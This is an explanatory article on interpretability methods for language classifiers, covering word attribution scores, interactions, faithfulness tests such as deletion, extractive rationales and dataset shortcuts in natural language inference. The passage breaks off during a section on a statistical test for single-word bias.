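# Explaining model decisions that depend on reasoning rather than on single words

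## What an explanation of a decision is, and how tasks differ

An explanation of a model's decision is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. For language models, explanations range from a few marked words to a full page of written reasoning. Which format works depends a good deal on how the model reached the decision.

One model reads a film review that contains the word "superb" and labels the review positive. Another reads "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking" and labels the pair a contradiction, on the usual convention that both sentences describe the same scene. The second task is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a first sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open.

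Underlining "superb" explains most of the first decision, but the sentence pair has no such word. "Two men are walking" follows from "Two men are strolling along a beach", while "Two men are outdoors" neither implies it nor rules it out. The words "men" and "walking" are therefore evidence of a contradiction only when compared with the premise. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) uses this pair as its worked example and justifies the label by matching "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking". Each of these phrases is a span, a run of consecutive words with a meaning of its own.

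The difference has a simple mathematical form. A classifier computes a score for each label, and for the film review the positive score is close to a sum:

score ≈ b + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

Here b is the score with every word blanked out, and aᵢ is the effect of the i-th token (a word or piece of a word). If "superb" adds 3 points and all the other words together add half a point, the list of these numbers is nearly the whole explanation. Feature attribution methods produce such lists by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The sum fails for the sentence pair because the effect of "men" changes with the subject of the premise. That decision depends on compositional inference, which means reaching an answer by combining several pieces of information when none settles it alone. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several tokens and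 the sum of their separate effects.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) named the assumption behind word-by-word scores the "linearity assumption": some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other. They observed that others' methods rely on this assumption and were careful not to endorse it.

Their caution was justified, since even film reviews satisfy the assumption only roughly. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) discuss the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. Methods that score words one at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which don't show that the two words form a double negative. In a follow-up, *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) took 20 film reviews of 256 to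 512 words, masked random subsets of the words and tried to predict a small sentiment model's output on the masked copies. As they supplied more copies, predictions from a sum of separate word effects stopped improving, while predictions from a formula that allowed for combinations of words kept improving. So no list of word scores can fully express how the model's output depends on the words, though 20 reviews and one model are too few to establish how large the missing part usually is.

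In the same experiments, dropping one member from one of the strongest interactions left a smaller combination that was also among the strongest in over 80% of cases. A list of word scores will therefore often contain the right words but not show that they act jointly.

The division of tasks used here comes from Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They distinguished "information extraction" tasks, in which some subset of the input words is enough to predict the label, from "reasoning" tasks, which require commonsense or world knowledge. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question that asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The answer is "have fun", but no selection of words from the question explains why, so a human annotator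 had to add the reason: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." They argued that extracted words necessarily fall short for such tasks, and then ran experiments on commonsense questions and inference pairs.

They separate tasks by whether the necessary information is in the input, which is a different distinction from the one between sums and combinations. They classed natural language inference as reasoning and fact-checking as extraction. Ray Choudhury and colleagues treat the two alike, because a fact-checker also has to compare a claim with a piece of evidence. Both choices are reasonable. A word list can fail because the words matter only in combination, as with the runners and walkers, or because the deciding fact is not in the text, as with the hamburger. It can also fail because the answer depends on an intermediate result, as when calculating 17 × 6 + 4 requires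 first finding 102 or some equivalent. Many tasks combine these difficulties.

A more serious limit is that the argument concerns what a person needs in order to see why the correct answer is correct, not how a given model arrives at it. A model may label the sentence pair a contradiction by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right label in a dataset without the reasoning that the task's designers had in mind. For instance, the hypothesis might contain a word that is common in contradictions. In that case, highlighting that single word is enough to explain the decision, however much reasoning the task seems to demand. The format of the explanation therefore has to match how the model reaches its decisions, and the task description offers only a first guess at that.

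### Five formats

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found three formats: highlights, free-text rationales and structured explanations. Explanations now also include the chains of thought that language models write and descriptions of models' internal computation from interpretability research.

| Format | What it consists of | Small example |
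|---|---|---|
| Highlight | Marks on the parts of the input that mattered to the decision | "superb", underlined in a positive review |
| Free-text rationale | Ordinary sentences, which may contain things absent from the input | For a dog on a track and a dog in a yard: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" |
| Structured explanation | A fixed form, such as a proof, a tree of inferences or a program | Copper is a metal; all metals conduct electricity; therefore copper conducts electricity |
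| Chain of thought | Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer | Three boxes of 12 make 36; 36 less 5 is 31; the answer is 31 |
| Account of internal computation | A description of the internal states behind an output | For the capital of the country where the Rhine meets the sea: Rhine → Netherlands → Amsterdam |

Highlights use only words from the input, so they are short and easy to test. Free-text rationales can supply a missing fact, like the one about race tracks, but they can also contain a fact that played no part in the model's decision. Structured explanations are more constrained than free-text rationales. In one family of datasets, for example, annotators had to link a science question to its answer through a chain of separate facts, so that a reader can check each link.

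Chain of thought looks like a free-text rationale but differs mainly in purpose and timing. According to Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, researchers introduced it to make models more accurate by having them reason step by step before answering. A free-text rationale can come before the answer, after it or together with it. The steps in a chain of thought come before the answer and can influence it, but they don't necessarily show how the model reached it. They may instead justify an answer that the model would have given anyway.

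Other explanations describe a model's internal computation. Butler and colleagues say that their own method finds which combinations of inputs matter, while work on a model's internals addresses how the model computes with those inputs. One way to present that computation is an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal states influenced which others on the way to an output. In the Rhine example, such a graph might show a state that corresponds to "Netherlands", a word that occurs in neither the question nor the answer. Sun cautions that a match with selected internal signals may cover only part of the computation.

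### Faithful, plausible, useful for prediction

Three properties keep coming up when researchers judge explanations, and an explanation can have any of them without the others.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg think the combination of high plausibility and low faithfulness may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge would have been more wary of a less convincing explanation.

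Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should have no part in judging faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, agreement with human annotators' highlights is evidence only of plausibility. They also reject declaring a method unfaithful because of one counterexample, since every explanation simplifies and counterexamples will always turn up. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and they suggest that the same method might be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for question answering.

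Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output, including its mistakes. Researchers usually measure it as the gain in prediction accuracy when people see explanations as well as inputs. If readers correctly guess 70 of 100 outputs from the inputs alone and 78 with explanations, the gain is 8 percentage points. This is a more demanding test than asking people to rate explanations. In the user studies of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), ratings of explanation quality did not predict how much the explanations helped.

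Tests with people are expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as the observers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) describe a problem with this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They built test sets in which the model under study was right half of the time, so an observer that always gave the correct label would match the model's answer in 50% of cases. On several datasets, language-model observers given only a task description and the label names matched it in more than 70% of cases, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of its errors without seeing any explanations. Adding explanations then raised the match rate only slightly. A high match rate therefore doesn't show that explanations help, and they should be judged by how much they improve on the rate without them.

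An explanation can also be useful without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model relied on.

### Testing a highlight by deletion

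We can test the faithfulness of highlights directly by deleting words and seeing how the model's confidence changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, built on earlier work to define two measures that have since become standard. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to its original label y on the input x.

comprehensiveness = p(y|x) − p(y|x without the highlight)

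sufficiency = p(y|x) − p(y|highlight only)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the evidence should lower the model's confidence. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because it measures how much confidence the model loses when only the highlighted words remain. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the words highlighted as evidence.

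Invented numbers for the runners and walkers show how the measures work. Suppose the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95, and someone highlights "women" and "men". Deleting these two words lowers the probability to 0.85, so comprehensiveness is 0.10. Keeping only these two lowers it to 0.70, so sufficiency is 0.25. If the highlight also includes "running" and "walking", deleting all four words lowers the probability to 0.40, and keeping only those four gives 0.93. Comprehensiveness rises to 0.55 and sufficiency falls to 0.02, both large improvements.

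A low comprehensiveness score, like that of the smaller highlight, can mean that the highlight is irrelevant or that it is only part of the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the words had little influence. Here "women" and "men" may have had a lot of influence, but the clash between running and walking was enough to support the label without them. Wiegreffe and Marasović give a similar example from a film review, which calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and declines to "waste any more words on it". The review is still plainly negative without the words "extraordinarily horrendous".

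Comparing scores between tasks is also risky, because input lengths differ. DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a simple formula to a model's outputs on altered copies of the input. They kept the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. Sufficiency was 0.093 for film reviews and 0.389 for inference pairs, but length alone could account for much of this gap. The reviews averaged 774 tokens and the inference pairs 16, and 5% of 16 tokens is less than one token. Fact-checking also involves comparing two texts, but its inputs averaged 327 tokens and its sufficiency was 0.014. The gap between reviews and inference pairs is therefore weak evidence that a few words are enough to classify a review but not an inference pair. It is safer to compare highlights with random words on the same task. For film reviews, random words gave a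 sufficiency of 0.330, compared with 0.093 for LIME's highlights.

The best-known objection to deletion is that it makes unnatural inputs. The model will rarely have seen a sentence like "Two are running", and its confidence may fall because the input is strange, regardless of what the missing word contributed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme case, in which a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative and its decisions are explained by replacing the word with a blank token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the blank, which never occurred in training. Because that output comes largely from accidents such as the random starting values of the model's parameters, the explanation partly depends on those accidents too.

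Their remedy is to add such inputs to the training data by including a copy of each training example with most of its tokens replaced at random and its label unchanged. The resulting models handled gaps far better and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets. But this remedy requires retraining the model. For a finished model from an outside supplier, the objection still applies, and a deletion score is best read as one piece of evidence among several.

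These deletion measures can't be applied to free-text rationales, because a rationale's text isn't part of the input. Sun describes a common substitute, which is to insert a word that changes the model's answer and then check whether the new rationale mentions that word. Some researchers object that this only tests whether a model's answers and rationales are consistent with each other, since both could change together even if the model computes them in quite different ways.

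## Film reviews: when single words decide

Highlights work best on film reviews, because reviewers put their verdicts into words like "superb" and "tedious". Software creates a highlight by marking the words with the highest attribution scores. Three common scoring methods are leave-one-out, Shapley values and integrated gradients. They all compare the model's output on the real text with its output when some or all of the words are missing, but they differ in which other words are present during the comparison.

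### Three ways to score a word

Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time. If f(x) is the model's score for a label on the text x, the score of the i-th word is

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) was an early application of erasure to language. According to the survey *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), the researchers set the erased part to zero and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They did this for units inside the network as well as for words.

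The method takes little computation, since it needs only one run of the model per word and one for the full text. It assumes that a gap in the text has no effect of its own, the familiar weakness of deletion tests. It also assumes that a word's importance is its effect when every other word is in place, which fails when a review repeats itself. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "masterpiece", and the model adds 3 points in total whether it finds one of these words or both. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so both get a score of 0, although together they account for all 3 points.

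Shapley values avoid this result by averaging over many situations. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a joint gain among players. For a text, imagine adding the words to a blank page one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the score changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

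Here n is the number of words, and f(S) is the model's score when only the words in the set S are present. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i, including the empty set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. In the example, "superb" comes first in half of the orders and adds 3 points, and comes second in the other half and adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 1.5. "Masterpiece" has the same value.

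*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method that explains a prediction by giving each input feature a number and adding the numbers up. The paper proves that only one explanation of this form has a certain set of desirable properties. That is a reason to choose one list of numbers over another, but it doesn't establish that a list of numbers is a good summary of the model.

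Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A 20-word sentence has 1,048,576 subsets of words, and a full review has far too many to try, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample. Most of those subsets are nothing like normal text, so the assumption about gaps is harder to accept here than for leave-one-out.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, requires access to the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method starts from a baseline x′ that stands for an absence of information and moves in a straight line to the real input x. At each point along the line it takes the gradient, which is the rate at which the score responds to a small change in the input. For one input number xᵢ the result is

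IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In words, this is the distance travelled multiplied by the average gradient along the way. A token's score is the sum of these products over all the numbers in its embedding. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an all-zero embedding as the baseline.

The resulting scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and on the baseline. This property is called completeness. Shapley values also have it, with the blank text as the baseline, but leave-one-out scores don't.

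*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the claim that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain axioms. One axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Another requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) qualifies the claim. Several sets of axioms lead to integrated gradients, which counts in its favour, but each proof fixes in advance the class of methods and the path from baseline to input. Integrated gradients uses a straight line, and there is no linguistic reason to choose one. A point halfway between a row of zeros and the embedding of "superb" usually corresponds to no word, yet the method relies on the model's behaviour there.

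These differences disappear when the model's score is a sum of separate word effects. For example, suppose a review is cut down to "funny", "moving" and "overlong". If the model starts at 0.5 and adds 2 for "funny", 1.5 for "moving" and −1 for "overlong", the full score is 3.

| Word | Score without the word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 1.0 | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
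| moving | 1.5 | 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| overlong | 4.0 | 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0 | −1.0 |

Adding "funny" to a blank page raises the score from 0.5 to 2.5. Adding it after "moving" raises the score from 2 to 4, after "overlong" from −0.5 to 1.5, and after both from 1 to 3. The change is always 2, so the Shapley value of "funny", a weighted average of these changes, is 2 whatever the weights. Integrated gradients gives the same values if the score also changes at a steady rate along the path.

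### "Not good"

The middle column of the table gives the scores of a model that has learned how "not" changes the meaning of "good". The last column gives the scores of a different model that simply adds 0.25 for "good" and −2.25 for "not".

| Words present | Model that reverses "good" | Model that only adds |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | +2 | +0.25 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −2.25 |
| "not" and "good" | −2 | −2 |

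For the reversing model, the Shapley value averages each word's contribution over two orders. If "good" comes first, it adds 2 and "not" then subtracts 4. If "not" comes first, it subtracts 0.5 and "good" then subtracts 1.5. The Shapley values are therefore (2 − 1.5) / 2 = +0.25 for "good" and (−4 − 0.5) / 2 = −2.25 for "not".

These are exactly the values for the model that only adds, so a highlight would show a faint positive "good" and a strongly negative "not" for both models. In the reversing model, "good" by itself is worth 2 points and "not" by itself is almost neutral, but a reader of the highlight would naturally conclude that "not" works like "awful" and that "good" hardly matters. Deleting "not" raises the reversing model's score to +2 and the adding model's to only +0.25, and the highlight doesn't show this difference.

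The other two methods don't fix the display. Leave-one-out gives "good" −1.5 and "not" −4, which makes "good" look like a negative word. The two scores add up to −5.5, but the model's score changed by only −2. For integrated gradients, suppose the score between the four cases follows the simplest formula that fits them, 2g − 0.5n − 3.5gn, where g and n run from 0 to 1 as "good" and "not" fade in. Along the straight line, the gradient for "good" falls steadily from 2 to −1.5 and averages 0.25, while the gradient for "not" falls from −0.5 to −4 and averages −2.25. These averages match the Shapley values.

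The term −3.5gn is the interaction, and the Shapley calculation gives half of it to each word. Some methods report interactions separately, but for a short phrase in a film review it is simpler to highlight "not good" as one unit.

Whether a model needs the repair depends on whether it handles negation at all. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* lists words from film reviews whose removal improved a recurrent network's predictions, including "thrill" in "the thrill is long gone", "bravura" in "a bravura exercise in emptiness" and "n't" in "isn't it great?". The first two sentences are negative and the third is positive. This suggests that the network treated "thrill" and "bravura" as praise and "n't" as criticism, regardless of context. If so, scores for individual words described its mistakes well.

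### Classifiers that see only the selected words

All of these scores come from outside the model, after it has made its decision. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the highlight into the model instead. Their system has two neural networks. The generator reads the whole text and marks each word as selected or not. The encoder then predicts the rating from the selected words alone. Training adjusts the two together to lower a single cost:

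cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected)

The term with λ₁ keeps the selection short. The term with λ₂ favours phrases over scattered words, because every separate fragment adds switches. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. Trying every selection would take too long, so training samples a few selections for each text and averages over them. It does not use highlights made by people.

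Lei and colleagues tested the system on beer reviews, in which writers rate appearance, smell and other aspects separately. For a review with a high appearance rating, the system should select something like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The researchers measured how many of the selected words fell in sentences that people had labelled as describing the right aspect. The figure was 96% for appearance, with 14% of the words selected, and 95% for smell and 80% for palate, each with 7% selected. A comparison model that picked words by their attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, reached 81%, 88% and 65%.

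These figures depend on which reviews were used for training. Ratings of different aspects have an average correlation of 63.5%, so remarks about smell help predict the rating for looks. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on a subset of reviews in which the aspects were less correlated. A system trained on the full data might well have selected words about smell to predict the rating for looks, and its highlights would have accurately shown that it used this shortcut.

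The method works when a small part of the text is enough for the label, because the encoder then loses little information when the rest is removed. Removing words can even improve results. A second experiment tested the method on finding similar questions on a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, where users often describe their problem in too much detail. A version that kept about 12% of the words scored 54.6 on a standard retrieval measure, compared with 53.0 for the full question body and 60.0 for the title alone. When the deciding fact is not in the text, later systems of this kind pass a written sentence to the classifier instead.

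In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) also tried to match full-text accuracy using only a subset of the words. On 220,000 beer reviews, their word-selection method gave lower prediction errors than a version of Lei and colleagues' approach.

For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues trained several models that select tokens from a film review and one that reads the whole review, then compared them. They scored the models by F1, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, and also used F1 to measure the overlap between the selected tokens and human highlights. The results date from 2019 and involve models far smaller than current ones, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

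| Model | What the classifier reads | F1 on labels | Overlap with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with a further recurrent layer | The whole review | 0.970 | not applicable |
| Lei-style model, no human highlights in training | Selected words | 0.920 | 0.322 |
| Lei-style model, trained with human highlights | Selected words | 0.914 | 0.285 |
| Two BERT models in sequence | Selected sentences | 0.860 | 0.145 |
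| Older recurrent pipeline | Selected sentences | 0.750 | 0.139 |

The best extracting model lost only 0.05, yet its selections overlapped little with what people had marked. Long reviews repeat their verdict many times, so a model and a human annotator can select different passages that are each enough to determine the label. Poor agreement with people is therefore weak evidence against a highlight on this task.

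In the same table, ERASER reports a similar loss on natural language inference, a task that requires comparing two sentences. Lei-style models scored 0.903 and 0.917, against 0.960 for a full-text model. A classifier that receives only "women" and "men" can still compare them, so the small loss on film reviews does not prove that single words decide them. A selection shows which words were enough for the classifier, but not whether it added them up or combined them in some other way.

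DeYoung and colleagues regard these highlights as faithful by construction, because the classifier receives no other text. But the generator reads the entire review, and no one explains its choices. In principle, it could determine the sentiment itself and pass it on in code, for instance by selecting a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one. The classifier would learn the code, and the cost function would reward such a short selection. The 96% figure for beer reviews is good evidence that this didn't happen there, but developers have to check each new system they train.

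ERASER also compared scoring methods on a trained film-review model, and the ranking depended on the measure. LIME scored highest on comprehensiveness, a deletion test, with 0.187, followed by gradients with 0.142, attention weights with 0.129 and random scores with 0.058. The three methods ranked in the opposite order on agreement with human highlights, where attention weights scored 0.417, gradients 0.385 and LIME 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random scores. A designer who chose the method with the most sensible-looking highlights would have picked attention weights, which did worst of the three on the deletion test.

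### Quotations from large language models

Training a separate generator, or running a model thousands of times on altered texts, is impractical for many large language models, some of which are available only through a paid interface. A more practical alternative is to ask the model to quote the passages that support its answer. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) tested this with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 examples from each of five datasets. Both models are now several generations old, and none of the datasets contains film reviews. The most similar dataset consists of Wikipedia discussion comments in which annotators marked personal attacks, since an insult usually takes only a few words.

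| What the model received | GPT-4 accuracy | Gemini 1.5 Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The comment | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| The comment, with a request to label it and then quote evidence | 0.790 | 0.728 |
| The comment and the human-marked words | 0.813 | 0.832 |
| The human-marked words alone | 0.917 | 0.901 |
| The comment without the human-marked words | 0.533 | 0.563 |

Both models did best when they saw only the marked words. This result supports highlights, but part of the effect probably comes from the design of the dataset. Annotators marked words only in comments they had classed as attacks, so the absence of marked words is a sign that a comment is harmless. The drop in the last row is more reliable evidence that the decision depends on the marked words.

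Asking for quotations did not reduce accuracy when the label came first. When the quotation came first, GPT-4 scored 0.743 and Gemini 0.690, a little below their results without quotations. On this dataset, GPT-4 always returned at least one genuine quotation, and Gemini failed to do so for 4.3% of comments. Quoting was much harder with long scientific articles, where GPT-4 Turbo, a faster variant, returned no valid quotation in 40% of cases.

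Elbakian and Carton argue for quotations with an invented example from content moderation. Someone posts "I just had some b****'n great barbecue from a new restaurant!", and a model decides to remove the comment. The one-sentence explanation is that the comment uses the word "b****", "which is a personal attack". A chain of thought adds that the platform forbids personal attacks, so the comment must be removed. Both explanations are fluent, and a moderator who reads only the explanation has no reason to object. A moderator who reads a quotation of the comment can see at once that the decision is wrong, because the comment is plainly about barbecue.

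The example shows only that quotations help when they include enough of the surrounding words. Its quotation is the whole comment, and highlighting only "b****" would have misled the moderator as badly as the sentence did. A moderator who can see the original comment can also refute the sentence without a quotation, so quotations help most when the text is long or when reviewers see only the explanation.

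A quotation can do this job without being faithful. Elbakian and Carton accept that a model may not have based its label on the words it quotes, and they ask whether a bad quotation is a sign of a bad decision. It was on the Wikipedia comments, where the overlap between GPT-4's quotations and the human-marked words was 0.85 when its label was correct and 0.15 when it was wrong. Gemini's figures were almost the same. The dataset again exaggerates the contrast, because any quotation from a harmless comment counts as a complete miss. But the quotation in the barbecue example also comes from a harmless comment, and the moderator needs to notice that the quoted words attack nobody.

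### Highlights when the source of the answer is known

With film reviews, researchers can't be sure which words a model relied on, so they can only test highlights indirectly. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses constructed cases in which the source of the answer is known. The researchers first asked a model a question without any supporting text, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and the model answered "Newport" from memory. Then they added a passage falsely stating that the club is based in Ankara. If the model now answered "Ankara", the answer must have come from the passage, whereas "Newport" must have come from memory. In other cases they supplied two passages with different false answers, Ankara and Calgary, so the answer showed which passage the model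 had used.

The researchers compared four highlighting methods on five models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters: leave-one-out, integrated gradients, attention weights and their own method, MechLight. MechLight looks for the attention head (one of many small components that move information between tokens) that most raises the score of the model's answer relative to the competing answer. It then highlights the tokens to which that head gives the most weight.

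With one conflicting passage, the leave-one-out scores of the top five tokens removed about 20% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. MechLight scores removed about 17%, and integrated gradients and attention weights each removed about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed 25% and leave-one-out 18%, and the other two methods again did worse. Even the best method left most of the uncertainty in place.

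Integrated gradients did much better at finding the answer word. For cases where the model had copied its answer from a single conflicting passage, Sun and colleagues checked how high each method ranked that word, averaging 1 divided by its rank. The median was 0.345 for MechLight and 0.310 for integrated gradients, or roughly third place, compared with 0.175 for leave-one-out. Integrated gradients could therefore find the word "Ankara" and still be nearly useless for telling whether the model had used the passage, because its scores for the passage were much the same either way.

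MechLight's lead needs some discounting because the method uses information the others don't have. It needs both candidate answers in advance, and it selects its attention head differently depending on whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. In ordinary use, there is often no list of candidate answers to give it.

It is unclear how these results relate to deletion tests. Sun and colleagues were surprised that integrated gradients and attention weights did poorly, because both had scored well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. But in the two-passage experiments, they interpreted the better results of leave-one-out and MechLight as a sign that faithfulness and usefulness go together. At least, a good deletion score didn't guarantee that a highlight would identify the source.

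Sun and colleagues examined 50 cases from each of four datasets in which the highlights missed the answer word altogether. In about a third of these cases with short passages, punctuation or filler such as "The" ranked at the top. In longer passages, the highlights often fell on a name or description next to the answer. In other cases, they fell mainly on words in the question, such as "What" and "Who".

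Every method also had a positional bias in long texts with two passages. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to rank the later passage higher even when the answer came from the earlier one, while attention weights and MechLight tended to favor the earlier passage. The pattern persisted when the researchers swapped the passages, so their content didn't cause it. The researchers leave open whether the models themselves are sensitive to position or the scoring methods introduce the bias. Anyone who uses highlights to trace an answer to one of several documents can test for this bias by swapping the documents and, if the answer stays the same, checking whether the highlight moves with the source document.

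## Inference questions that a model answers from one give-away word

On the best-known dataset for natural language inference, a classifier that never sees the premise can find the right label about two-thirds of the time. This is surprising because the label describes a relation between two sentences, so it seems that no single word could determine it.

That dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, with about 550,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption from Flickr and wrote three sentences: one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). One caption describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence mentions only "at least three people" on the dock. In the neutral sentence she sells the sticks to support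 her family, and in the contradiction she is "not taking money" for them.

Workers repeatedly wrote the entailed sentence by dropping details, the neutral one by adding a purpose, and the contradiction by adding "not". These habits left patterns in the wording.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how well those traces predict the label. They withheld the premises and trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word sequences of the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises include fiction and telephone speech, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

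In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. They also looked for give-away words by calculating what share of the hypotheses containing a word had a given label.

| Label | Words in SNLI hypotheses, with the share that have this label |
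|---|---|
| Entailment | "instrument" 90%, "least" 90%, "humans" 88% |
| Neutral | "tall" 93%, "birthday" 85%, "because" 83% |
| Contradiction | "nobody" 100%, "sleeping" 88%, "cat" 84% |

Most of these words are easy to explain. Describing people as asleep contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" contradicts the many captions about dogs. The instructions to the workers may also have contributed. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence that follows from a caption about two dogs running through a field, and Gururangan and colleagues found both "animal" and "outdoors" among the words most typical of entailment.

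None of the five words most typical of contradiction occurred in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, though, so the 67% comes from many different cues. Length is also a cue, since half of the neutral hypotheses have nine or more tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. In a dataset built by automatically replacing words with paraphrases, Poliak and colleagues found that the cue was probably bad grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Highlights can't mark length or bad grammar well, so a plain sentence naming the cue would be a better explanation.

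### Explaining a decision that rests on one word

Suppose a model has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping". Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The dogs are sleeping", it answers correctly. The faithful explanation highlights "sleeping" and nothing in the premise. A free-text rationale such as "Dogs cannot run and sleep at the same time" is true and justifies the label, but it describes a comparison that the model never made.

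Someone who believed the rationale would also predict the model's behavior wrongly. If the premise becomes "Two dogs are curled up in a basket, fast asleep", they would expect the answer to change, but the model will still answer "contradiction".

The highlight can mislead, because a reader who sees "sleeping" marked may assume the model contrasted it with "running". Reporting how the model's confidence changes with the premise helps. If its confidence in "contradiction" is 0.96 with the original premise, 0.95 with a premise about sleeping dogs and 0.95 with no premise (invented numbers), then the premise had almost no effect.

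A high hypothesis-only score shows that the cues exist, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses them. Gururangan and colleagues addressed this by dividing the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored 92.4% to 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap supports their conclusion that the models relied heavily on the cues, but a model that used only those cues would get most of the hard examples wrong, and these models got about 70% right. They must have used the premise for many decisions, so neither highlighting one word nor comparing the two sentences would correctly explain all of them.

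### A statistical test for single words

Some words lean towards one label by chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a test that separates chance from bias. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. For three equally common labels, the condition is

p(label | word) = 1/3 for every word and every label

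All the information then lies in combinations of words. To check a word in a real dataset, count its occurrences n, find the share p̂ that have a given label, and compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI, and z is the distance between the observed and expected shares, measured in standard errors.

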